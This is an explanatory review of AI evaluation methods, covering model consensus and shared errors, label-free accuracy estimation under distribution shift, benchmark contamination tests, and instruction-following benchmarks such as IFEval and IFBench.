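In a 2026 study by Rozza and colleagues, nine small models also shared more errors than expected by chance, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did on the financial questions. When two models from different families were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 11.6 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For two models from the same family, the difference was 10.3 points. Mixing model families, a common precaution, gave no protection against shared errors in this group.

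Part of the excess probably arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common may choose the same one. On an earlier set of 360 questions, a third of them free-form school mathematics problems, the excess was only 3.5 points for models from different families and 1.2 points for models from the same family. Free-form questions may therefore suit these methods better, provided the evaluator can tell when two answers match.

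Adjusting the statistics for errors that models share hasn't solved the problem so far. Rozza and colleagues added a "lure" to their statistical model, meaning a wrong answer that several models might choose. This made the combined answers 0.4 to 0.6 points less accurate.

### A consensus that worked

Agreement can still track accuracy very closely when models make different mistakes. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed eye charts to four chatbots (Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini) and asked which way each letter E pointed. They tested each chatbot in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, and the eight combinations had accuracies from 43% to 97%.

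Consistency within a chart did not indicate accuracy. On charts where every E pointed the same way, Gemini's fast mode gave a single direction for the whole chart in 96% of trials, but it was the least accurate of the eight combinations. Agreement with the most common answer across all eight was a much better guide, with a correlation with accuracy of 0.998.

That figure is based on only eight points from four chatbots, spread over a wide range of accuracy. Wasif and colleagues acknowledge that the result is slightly too favourable because each combination also contributed to the consensus.

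A bigger concern is that the consensus depended on which chatbots took part. On the chart where every E pointed up, Claude and Gemini got nothing right in fast mode and did poorly in reasoning mode, and the average accuracy of the eight combinations was only about 50%. The correct answer could still win because the errors were split between directions. Claude mostly mistook up for down, while Gemini tended to mistake it for right. With only Claude and Gemini, the consensus on that chart would have been wrong.

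Wasif and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the models are biased towards the same direction before trusting their consensus. This is easy on an eye chart, which has only four possible answers. For open-ended questions, an evaluator would need to know which misconceptions to look for.

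## Can accuracy on unfamiliar data be estimated without labels?

Rankings based on agreement use only the models' answers to one set of questions. Evaluators often also have labels for older, similar data. For example, a hospital may have thousands of scans that its doctors have labelled, and want to know how well a model will read unlabelled scans from another hospital.

Data like the examples a model's developers trained or tuned it on is in-distribution, and data from a different source is out-of-distribution. The difference between the two is called distribution shift. The evaluator has labels for some in-distribution examples that the model did not train on, but has only unlabelled out-of-distribution examples. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's accuracy on the out-of-distribution data.

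It is risky to assume that a model will be as accurate on unfamiliar data as on familiar data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested models on Camelyon17, a set of breast cancer tissue images from several hospitals. Models that found tumour tissue with 95% accuracy in images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, which probably explains much of the shift.

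The inputs to language models shift too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that users' prompts change significantly over time and differ between user groups and regions. One of its measures is how surprising new prompts are to a model tuned on old ones. This needs no labels, but surprising prompts are not necessarily hard, so the size of a shift is not enough on its own to estimate the model's accuracy.

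### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. If the model is well calibrated on the new data, its average confidence there equals its accuracy, so it could be used to estimate accuracy without labels. But models that are well calibrated on familiar data are often overconfident on new data. If a model's average confidence is 88% but its accuracy is 70%, the estimate is 18 percentage points too high.

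Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the labelled familiar data, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of the familiar examples exceed, say 0.6.
3. Count the share of new examples that exceed 0.6. If it is 75%, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

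The model does not have to be well calibrated, because if it is equally overconfident on both datasets, the threshold is higher to match. Garg and colleagues found ATC two to four times more accurate than earlier methods on a range of image and language datasets.

ATC still fails if the model becomes more overconfident on the new data. Suppose a model mistakes a new hospital's stain for a sign of cancer with 99% confidence. That confidence exceeds the threshold, so ATC counts the wrong answers as right. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that ATC's average error was 1.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, a remake of a standard image test, but 11.9 points on Camelyon17.

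A second model might catch some of these errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combined an image classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a general-purpose image model, giving more weight to the more confident model. They estimated the classifier's accuracy from how closely its predictions matched the combined ones. The average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for the best existing method. The error rose to 7.3 points when they replaced CLIP with SigLIP, another general-purpose model, so the second model added little.

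### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. Unlabelled data show how the inputs have changed, but not whether the correct answer for a given input has changed.

Suppose a clinic uses a model that predicts flu whenever a patient has a cough. In the familiar data, half the patients have flu. Of those with flu, 90% cough, and of those without it, 30% do, so 60% of all patients cough and the model is 80% accurate. In the new data, 75% of patients cough. This could have either of two causes, and the unlabelled data would look the same under both. If there is a flu outbreak, 75% of the patients now have flu and the model is 85% accurate. If the clinic has started to admit more people with coughs, a coughing patient is no more likely to have flu than before, and accuracy falls to 78%.

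A version of this problem arises for language models when the right answer depends on something the text does not show. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that ignoring these hidden variables can make accuracy estimates too optimistic. For example, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change after an election. A model that has not learned the result will give its old answer with the same confidence, so no measure based on the question or that confidence will reveal the error.

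### Agreement-on-the-line

Estimating accuracy therefore requires an assumption about the shift. One possible assumption is based on accuracy-on-the-line, a pattern that Miller and colleagues found in tests of more than 3,000 models. For many shifts, a plot of the models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data is almost a straight line. In their comparison of 219 models on the image test ImageNet and its remake, ImageNetV2, the line had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit.

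The line is straightest on a probit scale, which converts each percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. This stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. If Φ⁻¹ is the conversion, a is the slope and b is the intercept, then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

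Fitting this line directly requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer on each dataset. They found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement usually follows almost the same line, a pattern they call agreement-on-the-line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an evaluator can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on familiar data.

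Suppose one pair of models agrees on 85% of the familiar examples and 73.7% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 70% and 56.8%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.3. (In practice, the evaluator would fit the line to many pairs.) If a model is 90% accurate on the familiar data, its accuracy on the probit scale is Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The line gives 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.3 = 0.85, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of about 80% on the new data.

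The two lines do not match perfectly. For ImageNetV2, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, while the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model that scores 80% on ImageNet, the accuracy line predicts 68.7% on ImageNetV2 and the agreement line predicts 70.7%. This two-point gap is close to the method's average error on that dataset.

Shared errors are less of a problem here than when agreement on a single dataset is used as evidence of accuracy. If two models share errors on both datasets, their agreement is higher on both, and the line may hardly change. But if they share more errors on the new data, agreement falls less than it should and the accuracy estimate is too high.

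Baek and colleagues compared methods on eight image datasets where the pattern held. Their best version had an average error of 0.3 to 2.1 points on seven of them and 3.9 points on the eighth. The method needs at least three models, but these can be snapshots of one model at different stages of training. With snapshots, the average error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2. Nobody has fully explained why the pattern occurs, and it seems to be specific to neural networks. For other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, agreement and accuracy followed different lines.

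The pattern does not hold on Camelyon17, where the R² was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. The evaluator can see the poor fit for agreement without labels, and this is the method's main advantage over ATC, which has no such check. The method's average error on Camelyon17 was 5.5 points, less than half of ATC's. Even so, a hospital that saw such a poor fit would be wise to label some of the new images.

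### Copies of one foundation model

Most of the networks in those tests were trained separately and at length. Developers usually adapt a foundation model with much lighter tuning, so tuned copies of one model may keep many of the same errors. In 2024 Saxena, Kim and colleagues, in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested whether the method still works for such copies.

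To make the copies differ, they gave the final layer (which turns the model's internal representation into an answer) different random starting values, shuffled the training data differently, or trained each copy on a different 10% of the data. The table shows the average error of the resulting estimates as a percentage of the true score.

| What differed between copies | CIFAR10C (corrupted images) | SQuAD-Shifts Amazon | SQuAD-Shifts Reddit | SNLI |
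|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of the final layer | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Order of the training data | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Choice of training data | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

SQuAD-Shifts tests reading comprehension on text from new sources, such as Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. SNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. If the true score on the Reddit questions were 60, an error of 3.48% would be about two points.

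When only the order or choice of training data differed, the copies agreed almost as often on the new data as on the familiar data, so the agreement line predicted too small a drop in accuracy. Starting each copy's final layer from different random values made the copies' errors different enough to restore the pattern.

The advantage was sometimes smaller or absent. For BERT, random starting values gave an error of 8.6% on the Reddit questions, compared with 9.2% for shuffled data. When GPT-2 wrote its answers instead of selecting them from the passage, it had no separate final layer to randomise, so Saxena and colleagues randomised the small set of weights they had added for tuning. This did no better than shuffling the data, with errors of about 6.6% for both.

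Combining different foundation models also worked on language tasks. With tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, the error on the Reddit questions was 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for ATC. But this comparison left out datasets where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less, and ATC usually did better on those. For ImageNet pictures with added random noise, the R² was fairly high at 0.89, but the line-based estimate was off by 50% and ATC's by 13%. Evaluators who use R² to decide whether to trust the estimate therefore need a strict cut-off. Camelyon17 had an R² of 0.59 in these tests, so it would fail almost any cut-off.

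### Checking whether models see the same neighbours

Researchers at MIT and their colleagues developed a method for judging a foundation model before anyone has chosen a task for it. Such a model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which other software uses to make predictions. Comparing these numbers directly between models does not work, because two models can arrange the same information differently. MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model’s reliability before it’s deployed* compares representations to positions on a sphere. One model may put cats near the South Pole while another puts them in the Northern Hemisphere, and both may work equally well.

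Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, therefore compare neighbours instead of positions. They take a set of reference images and find the k images that each model places closest to the test image x. If the models choose mostly the same neighbours, the representation is probably reliable. For M models, the score is

NCₖ(x) = (1/M²) Σ Sim(Nᵢ(x), Nⱼ(x)), summed over all pairs i < j

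Here Nᵢ(x) is model i's set of neighbours, and Sim measures how much two sets overlap. Sim is often the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets each contain 100 neighbours and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or one third.

Park and colleagues trained groups of ten image models and used 5,000 reference images, with k = 100. They measured how well the score ranked test images by the accuracy of the predictions made for them. Kendall's τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 when the tasks used the same dataset as the models' original training, and from 0.01 to 0.16 on other datasets. A τ of 0.16 means the score puts two images in the right order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

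The correlation was positive in every test, while rival methods sometimes had negative correlations. But on the new datasets, a much simpler score, the length of the representation vector, did better in 7 of 18 comparisons. The method indicates which inputs are more likely to cause errors, but it does not estimate accuracy as a percentage. These tests covered only image models.

Training ten foundation models would be extremely expensive, so Park and colleagues later developed a version that makes slightly different copies of one model by adding random noise to its weights. On familiar data, this version did almost as well, with a τ between 0.12 and 0.32. It requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators don't have for most commercial models.

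### Models that are prompted, not tuned

Most people prompt language models without tuning them, and agreement-on-the-line does not seem to work for models used this way. Saxena and colleagues compared untuned snapshots of OLMo 7B, an open language model, and found that accuracy on familiar data was only weakly related to accuracy on new data. The same was true of agreement. It is also less clear which data counts as familiar for prompted models, since outsiders rarely know what the models were trained on. In practice, evaluators use whichever benchmarks they have labels for as the familiar data.

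*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) trained a small model to predict a language model's accuracy on a new task from its confidence scores. The estimates were about as accurate as testing on 40 labelled examples per task. A random sample of 40 gives an average error of about 6 percentage points for a model that is right half the time. No method tested was reliable in all 12 combinations of language model and task collection.

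*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tests a method for estimating accuracy on nine newer models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. At each step of an answer, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The method measures how widely these probabilities are spread at each step and summarises the pattern over the whole answer. A small classifier, trained on labelled benchmarks, uses this summary to predict whether the answer is right. The average of these predictions over a new benchmark is an estimate of the model's accuracy on it.

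They used ten mathematics and science benchmarks, training the classifier on some and estimating accuracy on the others. The choice of training benchmarks mattered more than the design of the classifier. Training on one easy and one very hard benchmark gave average errors of 3 to 15 points, depending on the language model, while training on two of medium difficulty gave 9 to 19. An adapted version of ATC, which used only the highest spread in each answer, had a median error of 8 points across all choices of training benchmarks, compared with 13 for the classifier.

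A small labelled sample from the new benchmark would often estimate accuracy as well as the label-free method. For a model that is right half the time, about 25 randomly chosen labelled questions give an average error of 8 points. An evaluator would need roughly 180 to match the label-free method's best-case error of 3 points. The label-free estimate is therefore most useful when an evaluator must monitor many kinds of question at once, or when even 25 labels would be hard to get.

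The estimates for whole benchmarks were sometimes accurate even when the classifier could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because averaging cancelled its mistakes.

Language models can also predict errors directly. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used them to predict text classifiers' errors, then ranked 15 subject areas by estimated accuracy. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between areas and when the predicted errors matched the real ones. An evaluator cannot check either condition directly without labels.

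Open-ended conversation has no accuracy to estimate, so Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried to predict the scores that a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, gave to answers in 11 categories of real user requests. For four of the nine models, predicted and actual category scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was statistically significant. A high correlation on the mathematics and science benchmarks did not guarantee a high one on conversations. For Ministral 3 3B, the correlation was 0.98 on the benchmarks and −0.22 on conversations.

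Memoli Buffa and Del Corro could not explain why the method works for some models and not others, so an evaluator has to test it on each model before relying on it. They also recommend retraining the classifier whenever the settings for generating answers change, because new settings can alter the probabilities without changing the model's ability. The largest model they tested, GPT-OSS 20B, had the largest errors on the benchmarks, and they did not test much larger commercial models.

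## How is generalisation tested when the training data is unknown?

Estimating a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data is difficult when only the developer knows what the model was trained on. Commercial language models train on much of the public web, so a question that looks new may have been answered years ago on a forum in the training data.

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, can raise the model's score without making it better at the task. Developers often state a cutoff date for their training data, but this does not rule out contamination. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pre-training data ends in September 2025 but its post-training data runs to May 2026. The review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. *Perfect score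 on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a stated cutoff of January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026, so its later training could have included the physics olympiad paper of July 2025. Only questions published after a model's release are certain to be new to it.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five types of contamination and argues that a private test set deals with only one. Another type arises during the test run, so nobody can rule it out when the benchmark is released.

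### Changing the numbers

A paraphrase keeps the answer the same, so a model that has memorised the answer can still pass. A template changes the answer in a way that a program can calculate. For example, one problem in GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, involves 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, which make 62 toys in total. The number of balls is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The template replaces the numbers with variables:

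balls = total − (blocks + animals + rings)

A program can then draw new values, such as 87 blocks, 46 animals, 52 rings and 312 toys, and calculate the new answer, 312 − (87 + 46 + 52) = 127. A model that has memorised "14" will get the new question wrong. The variants don't need to be labelled by hand, but someone has to write the template and choose a sensible range for each number.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote templates for 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 variants of each, changing names and numbers. They tested 25 models. In a second test, they added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

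| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain why most models did worse on the variants. They also proposed that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

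### Were the variants harder, or the drops just noise?

With only 100 original problems, a score of 88% has a standard error of about 3 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 6 points could be chance. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model's difference separately and found that only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the variants, while one did significantly better. It found weak evidence of a drop across the models as a group.

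Two of those four significant results look unreliable. The original table gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version the same score and standard deviation on the variants, although their scores on the original problems are 50% and 33%. The same thing happens with Llama 3 8B, so the repeated values look like a copying error.

The variants also tend to contain larger numbers. In the toy problem, the template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original values of 62 and 14. ICLR Blogposts estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic for this template correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the ranges were closer to the original values. This 4.5-point difference is almost as large as the model's whole drop, though it comes from only one template.

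Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and accounted for some templates being harder than others. The drop was significant for eight models. Gemma 7B, which had the largest drop in the original table, was not among them. After they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation except that the models were reproducing learned patterns. With only 100 templates, a non-significant result does not rule out a drop of a few points.

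Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of ICLR Blogposts, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a system that truly understands a school problem should solve every version of it, so any variation in its performance is evidence that it doesn't understand. This standard is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, but under it, an addition error counts as a failure to understand the problem.

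### Adding irrelevant information

Irrelevant clauses caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 repeat of this test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its version of the problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. The drops were about as large as before, but many of the clauses were ambiguous, such as one saying a price was different last month. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant, and on these the drop was between 0 and 2 points and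 not statistically significant.

A drop of a few points could go undetected in a sample of 117, but a drop of 30 points would not. The filter may also have favoured easy cases, because if GPT-5.5 recognises a clause as irrelevant, other models probably can too. A more lenient filter by Opus 4.6 kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still not significant. Newer models therefore seem able to ignore clearly irrelevant information in school problems, and some of the original drop may have come from ambiguous wording.

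### Changing the rules

A bigger change is to alter the rules of the task. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks. In one, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 27 + 16 is 43 in base 10 but 44 in base 9. As with templates, a program can calculate the right answer.

GPT-4 got 100% of the sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. To check that it had understood the instructions, Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked it for the number after a given one in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time. In another task, GPT-4 had to say whether a four-move chess opening was legal. Its accuracy was 87.8% with the normal starting position and 53.6% with the knights and bishops swapped; guessing would give 50%. It always gave the correct starting positions for the swapped pieces.

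Wu, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that some altered tasks may be harder, for example because base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average. But difficulty does not explain why GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and only 23.4% in base 9. Familiarity is a better explanation, since base 8 is common in computing. With step-by-step reasoning and 16 worked examples, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9, so it had some general ability that the first test did not reveal. Models that did well on the ordinary tasks also tended to do well on the altered ones. All four models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures do not show how current models would do.

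### Looking for traces of memorisation

Evaluators can also look for signs that a model has seen the test before. A model that trained on a question may assign a higher probability to the published wording than to a rewrite with the same meaning. A difference on one question is weak evidence, because the rewrite may be clumsy, so detection methods combine evidence from many questions.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models. LLM Dataset Inference checks whether a model predicts the suspect texts better than similar texts it wasn't trained on. When no such texts are available, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small language model to write imitations instead. CoDeC places another item from the same dataset before each text. This usually helps a model predict the text, so if it doesn't, the model may have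 been trained on the dataset.

Only 201 of the 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. On 32 small tests in which the models had trained on half of the datasets, LLM Dataset Inference was right 28 times and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference 12 times. CoDeC was right 16 times, but only because its verdict was always that the model had trained on the data. LLM Dataset Inference gave false positives when the unseen texts differed in style from the suspect ones, and unseen texts that closely match a benchmark are hard to find.

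These methods need the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, which outsiders often cannot get for commercial models. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki and Kanoulas (2026) compared methods that use only a model's answers. All had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

A test that finds no contamination may simply be too weak to detect it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest share of contaminated items that a test is likely to catch:

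smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e√m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the difference between the average detection scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. The formula assumes a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting contamination. If e is 0.5, a test with 100 items will probably miss contamination unless it affects about half of them. With GSM8K's 1,319 test items, the limit is about 14%. These figures are a rough guide, because sample sizes based on the formula proved unreliable in all nine direct trials. Shihab and colleagues also added test items to a small model's training data and found that paraphrases left a weaker trace than exact copies.

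Sometimes a model's behaviour gives a clearer sign of what was in its training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a study of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software bugs. Models given only the bug report named the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy, compared with up to 53% for other software projects. This suggests memorisation, though the models may just have learned more about the benchmark's projects because they are well known.

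### Using questions newer than the model

If a model does worse on questions published after its training cutoff than on older ones, it may have memorised some of the older ones. Finding enough new questions is difficult because the cutoffs for some leading models now reach mid-2026, which leaves only a few months of material.

*Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026) compares nine models on puzzles posted up to 2020 and on 56 posted after the cutoff used in the study. Every model did worse on the new puzzles, by 6 to 24 percentage points. The standard error of each difference is about 8 points, and only the three largest drops were more than twice that.

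Even those three drops are weak evidence of memorisation. Two of them, 24 points for Grok 4.7 and 16 for Sonnet 5.5, come from models whose training data runs to June 2026 and may include the "new" puzzles. Opus 5.5, which has the same cutoff, dropped by 6 points. The three models with data to June dropped by about 15 points on average, while the six with earlier cutoffs dropped by about 11. If memorisation were the main cause, the models with earlier cutoffs would probably have dropped more. The new puzzles may just be harder.

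Forecasting shows a clearer effect, because a model that already knows the outcome does not have to predict it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that every model with enough data was more accurate on questions that had resolved before its training cutoff. The difference was as large as 0.26 and substantially affected the ranking of the models. Using only the later questions reduced the lead of cloud-based models over locally run ones from 35.8% to 8.9%.

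Other studies have found little or no drop. *Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether models can work out the idea behind a research paper from its bibliography. Seven models scored an average of 2.7 points higher on 407 papers made public by 22 March 2026 than on 236 later ones. For a single model, the standard error of such a difference could be as high as 4 points. Using the same date for every model also dilutes any effect of memorisation, because a model's training data may end earlier. About 43% of the "older" papers came out after Qwen3.7-Max's estimated cutoff in January.

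In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on newer material as on older material. GPT-5.4 scored 78% on the newer items and 59% on the older ones, but there were only three newer items. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop in scores on recent exams. *InteractBench* (2026) compared scores on programming problems by year of release and found no sudden drop for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

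### What does a small gap show?

The gap between a model's scores on old and new questions reflects memorisation, any difference in difficulty, and random error. Suppose a model has seen 20% of the old questions and gets all of those right, but would otherwise be right 80% of the time. Memorisation then adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 points to its score on the old questions. For a 4-point gap to be even twice its standard error, each set would need more than 700 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars understate the uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

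If both sets are large and equally difficult, a small gap is good evidence that memorising particular questions has not raised the score much. The questions may still have been in the training data, because a model can be trained on questions without learning the answers. The model may also be unable to handle unfamiliar kinds of problem. For example, this year's medical exam has new questions but covers much the same material as last year's, so a model can do equally well on both and still fail on a case unlike any in its training data.

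## How is adherence to instructions checked?

Unlike tests that use templates or newly published questions, checks of instruction adherence don't need a right answer to score against, because the prompt supplies the standard. If a user asks for fewer than 100 words and no commas, anyone can count the words and look for commas without knowing whether the text is true.

Both demands are verifiable constraints. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) contrast these with instructions like "write with a funny tone", which have no clear standard and need a human or model to judge them.

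### Counting what a program can check

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval, the first widely used test of adherence, entirely from verifiable constraints. The constraints come in 25 types, including word limits, required or forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points and answers in lower case. The researchers started with simple requests, added one to three constraints to each, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the prompts by hand. The final set has 541 prompts containing 834 constraints.

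Even simple checks can give the wrong result. If the prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text would make an exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore has a strict score, which checks the response as written, and a loose score, which also checks seven edited versions and counts a pass if any version passes. The edits remove asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or some combination of these. The loose score can count a failure as a pass, since a response that is over its word limit may meet the limit once a line is removed.

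There are also two ways to count. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts on which the model met every constraint, and the constraint-level score is the share of all constraints that it met. Suppose a model answers two prompts with three constraints each:

| | Under 100 words | No commas | Uses "ice" twice | Prompt passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Response 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |

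The model passed one of two prompts, so its prompt-level score is 50%. It met five of six constraints, so its constraint-level score is 83%. The gap between the two scores grows with the number of constraints per prompt. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, will pass 73% of prompts with three constraints and 35% of prompts with ten.

On IFEval in 2023, GPT-4's strict scores were 76.9% by prompt and 83.6% by constraint. Its loose scores were 79.3% and 85.4%. Counting by prompt and counting by constraint can rank models differently. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) used IFEval to compare ways of speeding up one small model. One version passed 379 prompts and met 644 constraints, while another passed 375 and met 646. These differences are too small to matter, but they show why anyone publishing a score needs to state which count it uses.

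### Familiar constraints and new ones

By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraint types. They wrote 58 new types for a test called IFBench and added them to 300 unpublished requests from real users. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

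Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to the familiar constraints. But they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. Keeping a ratio of statements to questions, for example, is harder than avoiding commas. Scores therefore dropped both because the new constraints were unfamiliar and because they were harder.

One of their training experiments separates the two better, because only the training changed. For a constraint such as "at most N sentences", they trained some models on values of N from 20 to 40 and tested them on values from 1 to 20. These models did consistently worse than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

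Training on more varied constraints also helped models follow types they had not been trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 further types for training, none of which appear in IFBench, and combined them with the types in IFEval. After training on this mix, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench and from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval. Training on prompts with several constraints worked better than training on prompts with only one.

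Scores on both tests have risen since then. The table shows percentages that Alibaba Cloud published with its Qwen3.5 models in 2026, except for the last two rows, which come from Qwen's description of its 27-billion-parameter model.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 70.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 90.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.6 | 76.5 |
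| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 87.8 | 51.7 |

IFEval no longer separates strong models well. The top five models score within about four points of one another, and the standard error of a score near 93% on 541 prompts is about one point. On IFBench, the same five models' scores span 18.5 points.

In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the highest score (83.3%) on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard. The highest score in May was 82.9%, according to Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so that difference is well within the margin of error.

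A model can score low on IFBench and still be strong overall. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, but the leading Claude models scored only 54% to 59% on IFBench. An Artificial Analysis staff member quoted by Ai2 points out that scores cluster by developer, and that training in coding or tool use rarely improves precise instruction following.

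### Several demands over a conversation

Users often add demands as a conversation goes on and expect the earlier ones to hold. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow such accumulated demands by spreading one to three IFBench constraints over conversations with 4 to 10 user turns. A program checks only the final response, which must satisfy all the constraints. To make sure each task was possible, the researchers kept it only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts.

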